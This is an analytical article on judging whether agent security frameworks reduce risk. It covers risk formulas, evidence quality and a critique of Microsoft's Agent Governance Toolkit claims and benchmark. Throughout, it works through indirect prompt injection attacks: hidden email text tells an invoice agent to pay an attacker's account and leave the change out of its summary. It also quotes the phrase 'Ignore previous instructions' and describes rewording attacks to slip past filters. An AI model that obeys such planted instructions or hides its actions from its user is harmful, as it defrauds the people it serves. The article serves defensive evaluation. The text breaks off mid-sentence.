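# How to tell whether a comprehensive agent security framework actually reduces risk

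## Agents, security frameworks and the kinds of evidence offered for them

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools such as email, code or payments, rather than only answering in text. A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, makes the decisions. Ordinary software called scaffolding gives the model material to read and carries out the actions the model writes down. An agent security framework is a set of controls, rules or requirements offered as protection for an agent system as a whole. Software companies, standards bodies and at least one insurance start-up now publish such frameworks. Adopting one takes time and money, and reading its documents is not enough to tell whether it makes harm rarer or less costly.

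Only some products that use a language model need this kind of protection. NIST, the US standards agency, asked industry and researchers for advice in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). The request covers systems that make persistent changes outside themselves and excludes chatbots that do not act on their own. NIST notes that agents can run with little or no human oversight.

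### What changes when a model can act

A person usually has to act on a chatbot's bad answer before anyone loses money. An agent can act without that person. It also reads material written by strangers and holds credentials (passwords, keys and permissions) that let it send mail or move funds in its owner's name. Older software tended to separate these abilities. A spam filter reads strangers' mail but cannot pay anyone, and a payroll program moves money only by rules a programmer set in advance.

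Much of computer security also rests on assumptions about people. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the AI company Perplexity's reply to NIST, says desktop systems assume that most users act in good faith, that audits and real-world consequences deter many of the others, and that humans work fairly slowly. Under these assumptions, a company can give its staff wide access and accept the risk. The assumptions fit agents poorly. An agent does not risk losing a job, can make a hundred payments before anyone checks the log, and may mistake a stranger's instructions for its employer's even when it acts in good faith.

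Even an assistant that mostly answers questions can cause harm if it reads text written by other people. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test at the digital bank Bunq. The tester, who needed only an account number, sent a customer €0.02 and wrote instructions in the transfer's description field. When the customer later asked the assistant about recent transactions, it fetched that description with the rest and delivered a phishing message through the bank's own app. The test was a proof of concept, and Vissers and Van hamme's company, Blue41, sells protection for agents.

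### An attack on an invoice agent, step by step

The Bunq test used indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as an email or web page, to make the agent do what the attacker wants. (The prompt is the text the model receives.) A company might, for example, have an agent that reads supplier emails and pays the invoices in them.

1. A developer writes the agent's standing instructions, which are to check each invoice against the order book and pay what is due. The developer then connects the agent to the mailbox, the supplier records and a payment tool.
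2. The attacker, who has no access to any of these, sends an email that looks like a routine invoice from a real supplier. It also contains a passage that the mail program does not display. According to this passage the supplier has changed banks, payment should go to a new account, and the agent's summary need not mention the change.
3. The agent opens the email. The scaffolding copies the whole text, hidden passage included, into the same prompt as the developer's instructions.
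4. The model processes all of it as one run of text. If the hidden passage sways the model, it writes out a payment order with the attacker's account number.
5. The payment tool checks the agent's credentials, finds them in order, and pays.
6. The agent reports that it has paid eleven invoices. The company learns of the fraud when the real supplier asks for its money.

Engineers do not know how to fix step 4. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C compares prompt injection with an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers fixed the older attack by marking the form's contents as data, so that the database never runs them as commands. A language model has no such marking to enforce, because it only predicts the next piece of text from the text so far.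 Developers can make the attack harder by training a model to favour its owner's instructions or by labelling the email as untrusted. But David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and that a system which cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. Sublime Security also concedes, in *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools*, a sales page for a defence product, that no complete technical solution exists.

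The quiet ending in step 6 is realistic too. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, since superseded. In most of the scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent did the harmful thing and its final message to the user gave no sign of it. In one scenario, a fake marketing email led an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary of urgent mail. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for the most resistant to 8.5% for the least.

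Criminals have begun to try this on real inboxes. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026. Financial controllers received false invoices for around $88,000, and each email contained an invisible instruction telling any email agent to forward the message and its attachment to what looked like an accounts-payable address. This is a smaller request than the one in the invoice example, and perhaps a cleverer one, because agents routinely forward invoices. When Sublime tested the message on several models, some didn't mention the hidden text, some repeated it in a summary, and some recognised the trick and recommended reporting it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making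 cryptocurrency payments.

Companies that sell defences reported most of these attempts, and the reports do not establish how much money anyone has lost this way. Ordinary invoice fraud is certainly attempted on a large scale. Microsoft (2026) described a single campaign of more than a million emails that pressed accounts-payable staff to pay nearly $50,000. An agent that takes over invoice processing will also receive such emails.

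### Controls, threat models and what remains

A control is a single protective measure, such as a permission limit, a filter or a human approval step. For the invoice agent, a filter could catch the hidden passage before step 3, better training could make the model less likely to follow it at step 4, and a rule in the payment tool could block payments to any account not already on file. NIST groups controls similarly, into those that act on the model, those that act on the system around it, and those that rely on human oversight.

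A filter has to recognise an attack, which attackers can keep rewording, whereas the payment rule applies however persuasive the email is. David C therefore emphasises fixed limits outside the model, and cites a rule of thumb from the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model is processing information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Applied strictly, this would rule out the invoice agent, since no company lets a stranger pay bills from its account. A builder would probably have to split the job, so that the model reads the email and extracts an amount and an invoice number, and ordinary code pays the account on file.

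Nobody can judge a control without a threat model, which is a statement of who might cause harm, what they can reach and know, and what they want. For the attack above, the threat model is roughly an outsider who knows the mailbox address and the name of one supplier, can send email but cannot log in, and wants money. The payment rule works well against that person but does nothing against a dishonest employee who can edit the supplier records, or against an agent that pays the wrong invoice with no attacker involved. NIST also counts this kind of error among the security risks of agents.

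Test results depend just as heavily on the threat model. Dziemian and colleagues let their attackers see the conversation so far and told them exactly which action to aim for, which is more than most real attackers would know. But the attackers had only one turn and could not adapt to the agent's reply. The contest's percentages therefore measure how vulnerable the models were under those conditions, not how often attacks happen in the world.

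Three more terms turn all this into something countable. Exposure is the amount of activity in which harm could occur, such as agent-years, tasks run or money handled. The baseline is the same agent, model and task without the framework. Residual risk is the expected harm that remains after the framework is in place. With invented figures, suppose the agent handles 40,000 invoices a year, one in 2,000 carries a hidden instruction, 5% of those succeed, and each success costs €50,000:

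40,000 × 1/2,000 × 0.05 × €50,000 = €50,000 a year

From that baseline, a filter that cuts the success rate from 5% to 1% leaves a residual risk of €10,000. A cap of €5,000 on any unapproved payment leaves the success rate at 5% but cuts the residual risk to €5,000, provided the attacker cannot send ten invoices instead of one. A framework can therefore lower risk by making harm either less likely or less severe, and a test that counts only successful attacks will miss a reduction in severity. Of the figures in this calculation, companies are least likely to know the one in 2,000. Laboratory testing cannot supply it because it depends on what criminals choose to do.

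### Four products under one name

Anyone shopping for an agent security framework will meet at least four different things.

The simplest kind of framework is a list of threats. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, issued its first list for agents in December 2025. A list helps only when readers change what they build, because it cannot itself stop an agent from making a payment. It can still be very useful, since a team that has never heard of hidden instructions will not defend against them. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025) described organisations that had spent months deploying agents without proper security frameworks.

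A runtime toolkit is software that intercepts an agent's actions as it works. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* presents an open-source example that checks each action against written policy, in a fraction of a millisecond, before allowing it. Of the four products, only this one could itself stop the payment at step 5. Microsoft cautions that "no security layer is a silver bullet", and the toolkit needs the right rule to stop the payment. If the policy allows transfers to new accounts, the toolkit will let the fraudulent payment through. No rule about accounts will catch an invoice from a genuine supplier for goods that never arrived.

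A management-system standard covers how an organisation works. The standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which its publisher, ISO (2023), describes as dealing with policies and procedures "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". The standard does not itself block any action, so a company could in principle follow it carefully and still run an invoice agent with no payment limit, if its managers had assessed that risk and accepted it. But such a standard can require someone to assess the risk, record who is responsible for the decision and revisit it after something goes wrong. In a company where nobody had thought about the agent at all, this may lead to a payment limit.

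A certification scheme with testing adds an outside party who tries to break the agent. AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in 2025, combines a yearly audit with quarterly technical retests (Zeltser, *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*). The certificate itself does not stop an agent from paying a false invoice when one arrives. Certification can reduce harm beforehand, if a tester gets the agent to pay the wrong account and the supplier fixes the flaw, or afterwards, if a buyer rejects an agent that failed.

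### The evidence, and a fair word for checklists

Sellers and adopters can support these products with four kinds of evidence. A coverage claim is a statement that the framework has a control for every threat on some list. A certificate is an outside body's statement that something met a standard within a defined scope, which covers particular systems, versions, tools and a period of time. Red-team results record what happened when testers attacked the system to find its weaknesses. An incident rate is the number of incidents divided by exposure, and it can be compared between organisations that use the framework and those that do not.

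Anyone can write a coverage claim in an afternoon, but measuring an incident rate takes years of operation and honest reporting. OWASP's agent list and AIUC-1 both date only from 2025. Buyers therefore see a lot of evidence that is quick to produce. Much of it is checklist compliance, which shows that required items are present but not that they work.

A checklist sets a minimum standard, so it is not quite fair that security people often use the word as an insult. If an invoice agent has no payment limit, no log and no way to switch it off, a buyer can find this out from one page of questions, without paying for a red team. Checklists also give buyers and suppliers common terms, so that a small supplier does not have to answer forty differently worded questionnaires about the same controls. Certificates serve a similar purpose. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, keeps a public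 registry of providers' security credentials. Providers with an AIUC-1 certificate can show it on their entry, so that customers can assess their agents more easily.

Even a sensible control that a company has installed in good faith can fail, though. Suppose the checklist requires human approval for large payments, and the company has an approver. If she sees only the agent's summary, and the hidden passage told the agent to leave out the change of bank, she will approve the payment.

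## Turning "comprehensive" into a claim that can be tested

The supplier of that approval step could call its framework comprehensive both before and after the fraud, because the company had the promised approver and nobody had said what she would catch. Herley and van Oorschot's *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* finds that vague claims throughout security research leave it unclear what evidence would count against them. A buyer who wants to test "comprehensive" first has to rewrite it as a specific claim, ideally with the supplier's agreement.

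### A claim in five parts

A testable claim says which system, compared with what baseline, against which attackers, on which outcome, over what period. For the invoice agent, "comprehensive protection for AI agents" might become:

> Over the next twelve months, outsiders who try to get a false payment from the invoice agent, as configured on 1 January, will succeed in at most 1% of attempts, compared with 5% for the same agent without the framework. These outsiders can email the mailbox and know how the framework works, but cannot log in.

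The words "as configured" matter because a test of one set-up may mean little for another. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, defines the system as the model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data and safeguards. Each piece of evidence comes with a list of the components it depends on. A major model update would invalidate a test of how the model handles hidden instructions, but a test of a payment limit written in ordinary code could remain valid.

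The baseline is the part of a claim that is easiest to leave out of an advertisement. *Confronting medical grifting*, a paper on unproven blood treatments, recommends that doctors respond to untestable claims with questions such as "Compared to what?" For agents, *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) defines a defence's effect as the attack success rate with the defence minus the rate without it, where the rate is the share of a fixed set of test cases in which the attacker achieved their goal. A supplier who reports only a 1% success rate with its defence has not shown how much the defence changed that rate. Both measurements also need to use the same model, because some models resist hidden instructions far better than others, as the contest run by Dziemian and colleagues showed. A firm that installs a framework and changes its model in the same month cannot tell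 which of them helped.

A security claim with no stated attackers is either impossible to refute or far too easy to refute. Someone with the finance director's password can beat almost any agent framework, and the supplier can fairly reply that the product was never meant to stop that. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point about defences against inputs designed to fool machine-learning systems. It asks testers to stay within the threat model the defender has stated. It also asks defenders to assume that attackers know how the defence works, because it is unreasonable to expect that to stay secret.

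The outcome should be something the company would regret, such as a false payment. "Attacks blocked" is a poor choice because the number rises whenever criminals send more attacks. The claim also needs a limit on how many genuine invoices the framework may hold up, since otherwise a framework that blocked every payment would score perfectly. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) found that most published evaluations omit such false alarms.

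*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the same system can look safe when risk is measured per interaction and dangerous when it is measured per year. Suppose an agent handles 400,000 invoices a year, 200 of them carry a hidden instruction, and each instruction has a 1% chance of succeeding. On average, the agent handles 99.9995% of invoices without a fraud, but the company has an 87% chance of at least one fraud during the year.

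When estimates specify a unit and a period, later events can also show which was more accurate. Nuclear insurers once estimated one serious incident in about 400 reactor-years, while a government report of the time estimated one in 20,000. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on insuring AI agents, a later study found that only the insurers' estimate was of the right order of magnitude.

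### The risk formula

Risk, in the sense of expected yearly loss, is a sum over attack paths, which are the different routes by which someone could cause harm:

expected loss per year = sum over paths of (attempts per year × chance of success × loss per success)

The invented figures below are for the firm with 400,000 invoices a year, and for one path, hidden instructions in emails.

| Situation | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Loss per success | Expected loss a year |
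|---|---|---|---|---|
| No framework | 200 | 5% | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Framework, as tested | 200 | 1% | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Attackers adapt | 200 | 4% | $20,000 | $160,000 |
| Firm gives the agent five times the exposure | 1,000 | 1% | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Both | 1,000 | 4% | $20,000 | $800,000 |

Based on the test result, the framework saves $160,000 a year. If this path is the only one that matters, the firm should pay no more than that each year for the licence and staff time combined.

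The saving shrinks to $40,000 if criminals learn to word their emails around the framework. The 1% may have been accurate for the attacks in the test. But *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) notes that an adversary, unlike a flood or a worn-out brake, works to make past estimates wrong. The number of attempts can also change, sometimes in the firm's favour. Srivastava warns that attempts respond to the controls in place, and criminals who keep failing may try another company.

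In the fourth row, the framework works exactly as tested, but the reassured firm sends the agent five times as many invoices, and the expected loss returns to $200,000. Without the framework, the same workload would have an expected loss of $1,000,000, so the expected loss per invoice is still 80% lower. Whether the total has fallen depends on whether it is compared with last year's agent or with this year's larger workload without protection. A finance director may take a supplier's honest promise of a lower loss per invoice to mean that total losses will fall. Road-safety statistics avoid this confusion by giving deaths per mile driven alongside total miles.

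There is some evidence that people do relax in this way. Jardine (2020) surveyed 1,072 people and found that users of commercial antivirus software were more likely than non-users to report a security incident in the past year. The difference remained after a statistical correction. It fits the theory that protected people take more risks, but it could also arise because antivirus software tells its users about incidents that other people never notice.

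A firm can raise exposure without adding a single invoice, by letting the agent take more steps before a person looks at its work. If each step carries a chance *h* of a harmful action, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* gives the chance of at least one in *T* steps as 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*. With *h* at 0.1%, fifty steps give 4.9% and a hundred give 9.5%. (The paper describes this growth as faster than linear, but by its own formula it is slightly slower.)

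Most agents have more than one attack path. Suppose criminals also make 50 attempts a year with instructions hidden in attachments, and 2% succeed, adding $20,000 to the expected annual loss. The framework filters only the text of emails. If nobody changes tactics, the total expected loss falls from $220,000 to $60,000. But attachments are now the easier route, and if all 250 attempts use them, the total is $100,000. *MATRA* (2026), a method for modelling attacks on agents, therefore has analysts consider both the single easiest path and the total across all feasible paths. Srivastava notes that losses from different paths can be added even if the paths are not independent, provided nobody counts the same loss twice. The formula also works for errors with no attacker if occasions for error replace attempts.

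An average can hide how severe a rare loss would be. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of losing $10 million adds only $10,000 to the expected annual loss, although the loss might close the firm. For severe outcomes, Srivastava asks for a separate stress scenario, in which the firm assumes the event happens and works out whether it would survive.

### A ladder of evidence

The formula needs numbers, and most of what a supplier can show a buyer is several steps away from supplying them. The evidence falls into five rungs:

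1. A document describes the control.
2. Someone has installed the control on the agent.
3. The control works in a fixed test.
4. The control holds against adaptive attack, in which testers design their attacks around it.
5. Losses fall.

A document might require a person to approve every payment over $5,000. The buyer can then hold the supplier to that rule, and an auditor can notice if it is missing, but a developer could still connect a second payment tool that bypasses it. The second rung adds a test in which an inspector tries to send $6,000 through each tool and can find any that bypass the rule.

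An installed rule may still achieve nothing, as with the approver who sees only the agent's summary. Testers can check this by slipping false invoices into her normal queue and counting how many she stops. Srivastava credits human oversight only after a test like this, with planted errors and a realistic workload. The workload matters because an approver who catches nine out of ten false invoices on a quiet morning may catch far fewer on a busy last day of the month.

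Attackers will not stick to the prepared invoices. They may learn that she checks supplier names carefully but barely checks account numbers, or they may split one payment of $12,000 into three of $4,000. Carlini and colleagues say that withstanding non-adaptive attacks is necessary but not sufficient. Random tests can miss failures that an attacker, who doesn't choose inputs at random, might find. In an example from their paper, a system fails on one input in a billion, and a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

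A control can pass the fourth rung without reducing losses. It may stop an attack that no criminal would have attempted, or the firm may offset the gain by expanding the agent's work. Inferring lower losses from a pass repeats a mistake that *Confronting medical grifting* describes in medicine, where a seller sees that a treatment improves a blood measurement and infers that patients will live longer.

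Other fields have reached the fifth rung. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, American anaesthetists and their insurers began pooling claims records and used them to develop safer practices. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that many people consider this effort a major cause. So far, there are few records of claims involving agents. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) models insurance for agents and uses records of cyber and software incidents to estimate how large losses might be, but it does not treat them as direct evidence of how often agents will cause claims.

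The higher rungs do not make the lower ones unnecessary either. Losses can fall because criminals have stopped targeting invoices, and a firm that credits its framework for the drop will be caught off guard when they return. A drop in losses is much more convincing when the firm can also show that the control stopped attacks in a demanding test.

Srivastava's proposed method, R-BED, uses a similar ladder that rates each control as present, designed, observed or verified. A "verified" rating requires an independent party to check the measurements, so a control tested only by its own team can rate no higher than "observed". Srivastava states that nobody has validated R-BED empirically.

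### Herley's argument

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016) that many claims about security are impossible to refute. He reasoned that a successful attack shows that a system was insecure, but no observation shows that a system is secure, because security depends on what happens in the future. A system that has run for years without trouble may still have a flaw that nobody has found.

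Suppose a supplier says that no agent is secure without a prompt filter. To refute this, a sceptic would have to produce an agent that has no filter and show that it is secure, which cannot be done. If the agent runs for ten years without a fraud, the supplier can reply that the fraud is still to come. Herley mentions having used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but by the same logic this does not show that the password was secure.

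One successful attack on a filtered agent refutes the opposite claim, that a filter is enough to make an agent secure. So evidence can add measures to a list of requirements but never remove them. Lists grow, and nobody can say which items matter most. *Uncertainty in security* (2025) uses Herley's result to explain why organisations find it easy to add controls and hard to justify dropping them. Herley's own example is the advice to use a different password for every account. A user with 100 accounts and random passwords of ordinary strength would have to remember the equivalent of the first 1,362 digits of pi. A framework that claims to be comprehensive is especially prone to this problem, because every item on its list can be defended as necessary.

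Herley considers how a supplier might avoid this problem. The supplier could define security as meeting a set of goals, which anyone can check, but then "more secure" would no longer imply anything about fraud. Or the supplier could weaken the claim from "necessary" to "improves security". If firms with and without the measure then suffer equally, the supplier can still defend the claim in three ways. The measure may be like a lifeboat, which makes no difference to passengers until the ship sinks. Attackers may have ignored the weakness only because they had an easier way in. Or the attack may be too rare to show up in the comparison. If it hits one user in a million each year, researchers would probably have to follow millions of users for several years.

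### Does it defeat claims about rates?

Herley accepts that a claim of better observed outcomes under stated conditions can be refuted, because the groups with and without the framework may turn out the same. The supplier must state beforehand the conditions under which "no difference" would count as a refutation. The five parts of the rewritten claim set out those conditions. If outsiders of the stated kind make 200 attempts on the invoice agent, a success rate of at most 1% means no more than two false payments on average. If the claim were true, nine or more would occur less than once in a thousand such trials, so a buyer who counts nine can reject it. Srivastava adds that the buyer and supplier should fix the acceptable rate before the test. Afterwards, it is too easy to find a threshold that the result meets.

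The lifeboat reply is much weaker in a test, because testers supply the attacks and don't have to wait for rare ones. It remains strong on the top rung, where only attacks by real criminals count. Suppose a smaller firm receives 40,000 invoices a year and only 20 contain hidden instructions. If each attack had a 5% chance of success, the firm would have no fraud in 36% of years, and at 1% it would have none in 82%. A single year without fraud is therefore very little evidence of how well the firm's framework works.

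Critics have also objected that Herley relies too heavily on refutation. In *Practicing a Science of Security*, Spring, Moore and Pym (2017) reply to the later paper by Herley and van Oorschot, which relies on the same idea. They regard falsification as an outdated test of good science, and point out that astronomers and palaeontologists manage without controlled experiments. They count case studies, natural experiments, models and randomised trials as evidence, along with an understanding of how something works. This seems right for some controls. If ordinary code rejects every account that is not on file, an engineer can read the code and see why the invoice attack fails, without first counting frauds. Understanding how a control works is much less help with a filter whose workings nobody can follow. Researchers would also still have to explain what they mean by "comprehensive", since Spring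 and colleagues want them to make their claims explicit.

*Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (2024) is more hopeful. It accepts that a mathematical proof of security may not hold for the real system, but argues that each successful attack exposes a wrong assumption, and that correcting the assumption makes the proof match the system more closely.

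Evidence can sometimes weaken the case for a security measure by refuting the reason people gave for it. Organisations long made staff change their passwords regularly, assuming that a new password would shut out anyone who knew the old one. Herley and van Oorschot describe an experiment in which many of the new passwords were easy to guess from the old ones. Someone could still call the policy necessary, but would need a different reason.

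A comparison of rates can also make a true claim look false. Woods and Böhme's *SoK*, a review of research on cyber risk, shows that simple statistics can link higher security spending, and even installing updates, to more break-ins. Once researchers account for threat and exposure, better security is associated with fewer break-ins. For example, a bank that buys a framework because it is already a target for criminals will probably still suffer more fraud than a florist without one.

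## Checking which threats the framework covers

Long before anyone can compare fraud rates between firms, a buyer can check whether a framework has any controls on the ways she is likely to lose money. Suppliers usually answer this by publishing a list of threats with a tick beside each one. A buyer can learn little from the ticks until she knows what the supplier requires for a tick and how much of her own expected loss comes from each threat.

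### Three threat lists

Microsoft and several smaller suppliers measure their products against the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025. More than 100 industry experts contributed to the list, according to Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* (2025). The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

| OWASP category | What it could mean for an invoice agent |
|---|---|
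| Goal hijack | Hidden text in an email persuades the agent to pay an attacker |
| Tool misuse | The agent pays the same invoice five times |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Someone uses the agent's excessive permissions to edit supplier records |
| Supply chain | A plug-in that the developer downloaded contains malicious code |
| Unexpected code execution | The agent runs a program hidden in a spreadsheet |
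| Memory and context poisoning | A false account number gets into the agent's saved notes, and the agent uses it months later |
| Insecure communication between agents | An impostor poses as the purchasing agent and confirms a false order |
| Cascading failures | One agent misreads an exchange rate, and every agent that relies on it repeats the error |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | The agent's polished explanation persuades the approver to pass a false payment |
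| Rogue agents | The agent pursues some aim other than the work its owner gave it |

The list records what experts think matters across the industry, so some of it will not apply to a given firm. The categories also overlap. If hidden text leads the agent to misuse its payment tool and then mislead the approver, that one fraud falls under three categories. A firm that adds up its losses by category could then count the same $20,000 three times.

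MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. It is based on reported attacks and red-team demonstrations. The tactics correspond to stages of an attack, such as reconnaissance, getting in and doing damage, so ATLAS is more useful than a top-ten list for working out how an attacker might use an email to trigger a payment. It is weaker on attacks that nobody has yet noticed or tried.

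The third list, MAESTRO, is really a method for listing threats. Ken Huang, a security researcher, published it through the Cloud Security Alliance in February 2025. It divides an agent system into seven layers, which include the model, its data, the scaffolding, the servers and the other agents it deals with. An analyst asks what could go wrong at each layer, and then how a problem at one layer could spread to another. Because the method starts from how the system is built, it can find weaknesses before any criminal has used them, but it can also find many that no criminal will ever use.

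No general list can tell a particular firm how much it stands to lose by each route.

### How Microsoft's toolkit works

In April 2026 Microsoft announced its Agent Governance Toolkit as the "first toolkit to address all 10 OWASP agentic AI risks". A developer adds the toolkit to an agent as a software library, using extension points that agent-building software already provides. When the model writes a tool call, the toolkit checks it against a policy file, allows or refuses it, and logs the decision.

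Imran Siddique, who created the toolkit, gives the example of a bank's loan assistant in *Governance at the Speed of Agents* (2026). In the sample code, the assistant has tools to look up credit scores, look up loan rates and approve small loans, but only the first two are on the list of permitted tools. If the assistant tries to approve a loan, the toolkit should refuse, no matter how a customer talked the assistant into trying. The invoice agent's payment rule works the same way.

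The April announcement supports its claim by naming a control for each of the ten risks. It also cites more than 9,500 software tests, and Microsoft later raised that number to more than 13,000 on the project's front page. Such tests usually check that code does what its programmers intended, for example that a rule against deleting files blocks a deletion. They are useful, but they cannot show how many attacks on a working agent would get past the rules.

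A buyer can check the named controls by comparing the project's own three documents. Microsoft's *OWASP Agentic Security Initiative (ASI 2026)*, which the company describes as an internal self-assessment and not an audit, rates the toolkit's coverage as full for eight risks and partial for three. These eleven are OWASP's ten plus untraceability, which Microsoft added. The three documents name rather different controls for four of OWASP's categories.

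| Category | April announcement | Front page, version 3.5.0 | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal hijack | A classifier that judges intent | The policy engine blocks unauthorised changes of goal | Blocked text patterns; "full" |
| Supply chain | Signed plug-ins | No entry | A fixed list of permitted tools; "partial" |
| Memory poisoning | Several models vote | Integrity checks on memory | A log that reveals tampering, but no isolation of the memory; "partial" |
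| Human-agent trust | Approval workflows | Audit trails | Audit trails, with no approval workflow built in; "partial" |

Some of these differences may reflect changes between versions. But the claim to cover all ten risks appears on the front page above a table with no row for the supply chain. A buyer who relied on the April announcement might also expect an approval step that she would have to build herself. In these documents, "addressing" a risk seems to mean that the toolkit contains something relevant to it.

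### What it means to address goal hijacking

The hidden instruction in the invoice email falls under goal hijacking. Microsoft bases its "full" rating for this category on a filter that searches each incoming message for forbidden text patterns. Microsoft's *Governing MCP tool calls in .NET with the Agent Governance Toolkit* shows a similar scanner checking a tool's description. The tool has a misspelled version of a common name, and its description contains the phrase "Ignore previous instructions". The scanner gives the tool a risk score of 85 out of 100.

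An attacker who knows this will choose other words, such as "We have moved to a new bank, please use the account below." That message contains no suspicious phrase, and a filter that blocked it would also block messages from suppliers who really have moved. Microsoft reports that outside researchers worked out lists of blocked patterns from source code, and it now advises developers to keep such lists in separate configuration files. That makes the patterns harder to find, but a patient attacker can still discover them by trial and error.

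Microsoft claims much less in *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, which states that the toolkit does not detect indirect prompt injection that corrupts an agent's reasoning. The two documents are easier to reconcile if "full" means that the toolkit can limit what an agent does after someone has hijacked its goal. Such limits help when an attack requires an action the agent never needs to take, but they do little when the harmful action is also part of the agent's job. In Microsoft's example, an agent is allowed to read a customer database and post messages to a workplace chat. If hijacked, it could post the customer list to a public channel, and the toolkit would allow both steps because it judges each action separately. The invoice agent has the same problem, since a rule against forwarding would also stop it from forwarding invoices as part of its job.

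An installation mistake can also remove coverage. If a developer connects the toolkit but forgets to load a policy file, the toolkit allows every action, and Microsoft warns that the dashboard may still show the agent as "governed". The sample code on the front page also allows any action that no rule forbids, although the sample for Microsoft's .NET software blocks every action unless a rule permits it. A buyer can check for this in a minute by telling the agent to do something the policy prohibits and seeing whether the toolkit blocks it.

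### The 26.67% figure

The front page also reports a violation rate "in red-team testing" of 26.67% when the model had only written instructions to behave safely, and 0.00% with the toolkit. This appears to be what a buyer should want, since it includes a baseline.

The figures match those in Microsoft's *Benchmark*, a description of a test in the project's repository. The test has 60 prompts, fifteen of each of four kinds: direct commands to do something destructive, such as deleting a database table; attempts to talk the model out of its rules; appeals to false authority, such as a claim that the request comes from the chief technology officer; and legitimate requests. The baseline let through 12 of the 45 forbidden requests (26.67%), and the toolkit let through none. Neither blocked a legitimate request.

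The test appears to have involved no language model. The description says that the baseline "simulates an LLM" and gives an average response time of 0.02 milliseconds, while the front page puts a call to a real model at about a second. The description also says that the simulated model catches about 80% of direct commands and about 30% of attempts to persuade it. Those rates alone would produce 13 or 14 failures, more than the 12 reported for all three kinds of forbidden request together.

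The 26.67% figure comes from a stand-in that programmers wrote, so a real model might do much better or much worse. The 0.00% result is more informative, but narrow. The protected agent could only run read-only database queries and open files in one folder, and the toolkit blocked everything its own rules prohibited, as the benchmark had hypothesized. A test of goal hijacking would also need attacks that ask for something the rules permit and are hidden in material the agent reads while working.

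Other sources repeat the figure without these details. It appears on the page for *Agent Control Plane*, a related package from Siddique. PolicyLayer's *Microsoft AGT Proved Deterministic Enforcement. Where the Next Problem Starts* says the figure "should end the argument" about whether such rules are worthwhile. It also describes the test scenarios as mapped to the OWASP list, but the benchmark's description shows no such mapping. PolicyLayer is right that a firm should not leave enforcement to the model. That point rests on how rules in ordinary code work and doesn't depend on this benchmark.

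### From entry to loss

Rubinlake's *Agent Governance Toolkit*, a consultancy's assessment, advises firms to try the toolkit on one non-critical agent and measure how much of their real risk it covers. A firm can measure this for any framework in four steps.

1. List the attack paths, each from the point of entry to the loss. Working backwards from the losses helps, because a firm knows what it would hate to lose better than it knows how criminals think.
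2. Write the control beside each step of each path. Where there is none, write "none".
3. Estimate each path's share of the expected yearly loss, using the risk formula from the previous section.
4. Test whether the controls on a path fail together.

For two of the invoice agent's paths, the second step might produce this:

| Step | False payment | Stolen invoices |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's email arrives | Text filter | Text filter |
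| The model follows the hidden instruction | Model's training | Model's training |
| The agent calls a tool | Rule: pay only accounts on file | None; forwarding is normal work |
| A person could intervene | Approver, who sees the agent's summary | None |

The table shows that the payment rule and the approver have no effect on the right-hand path, where the only defenses are a filter and the model's own resistance. A list of controls would include both and look reassuring, but it would not show this gap.

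Firms also need to record why a box is empty. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (2026) matches controls to the OWASP categories for an agent that writes software, and puts at least three categories out of scope. It excludes communication between agents because the system has only one agent, which is a good reason. It also excludes human-agent trust exploitation, because a lone researcher in a laboratory cannot realistically simulate being deceived by the agent. That is a fair reason to leave a category out of an experiment, but a buyer who copied the table would drop a risk from her estimate because it is hard to test.

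If an attack path has a control, the next step is to find out how often the control works on that path. Prediction Guard, which sells a control system for agents, published results by attack category in *Red Teaming Agentic AI*. At the time of testing, its product blocked only 33% of attacks in two categories, memory poisoning and cascading failures. A coverage chart would have shown both as covered. *The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (2026) recommends measuring the rate of unsafe actions separately for each attack path, and requiring human approval for sensitive actions until the rates meet a target.

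The fourth step is the one that firms are most likely to skip, and it can change the answer a great deal. Suppose that the filter misses 10% of hidden instructions and the approver misses 10% of false payments. If the two fail independently, 1% of attacks get past both:

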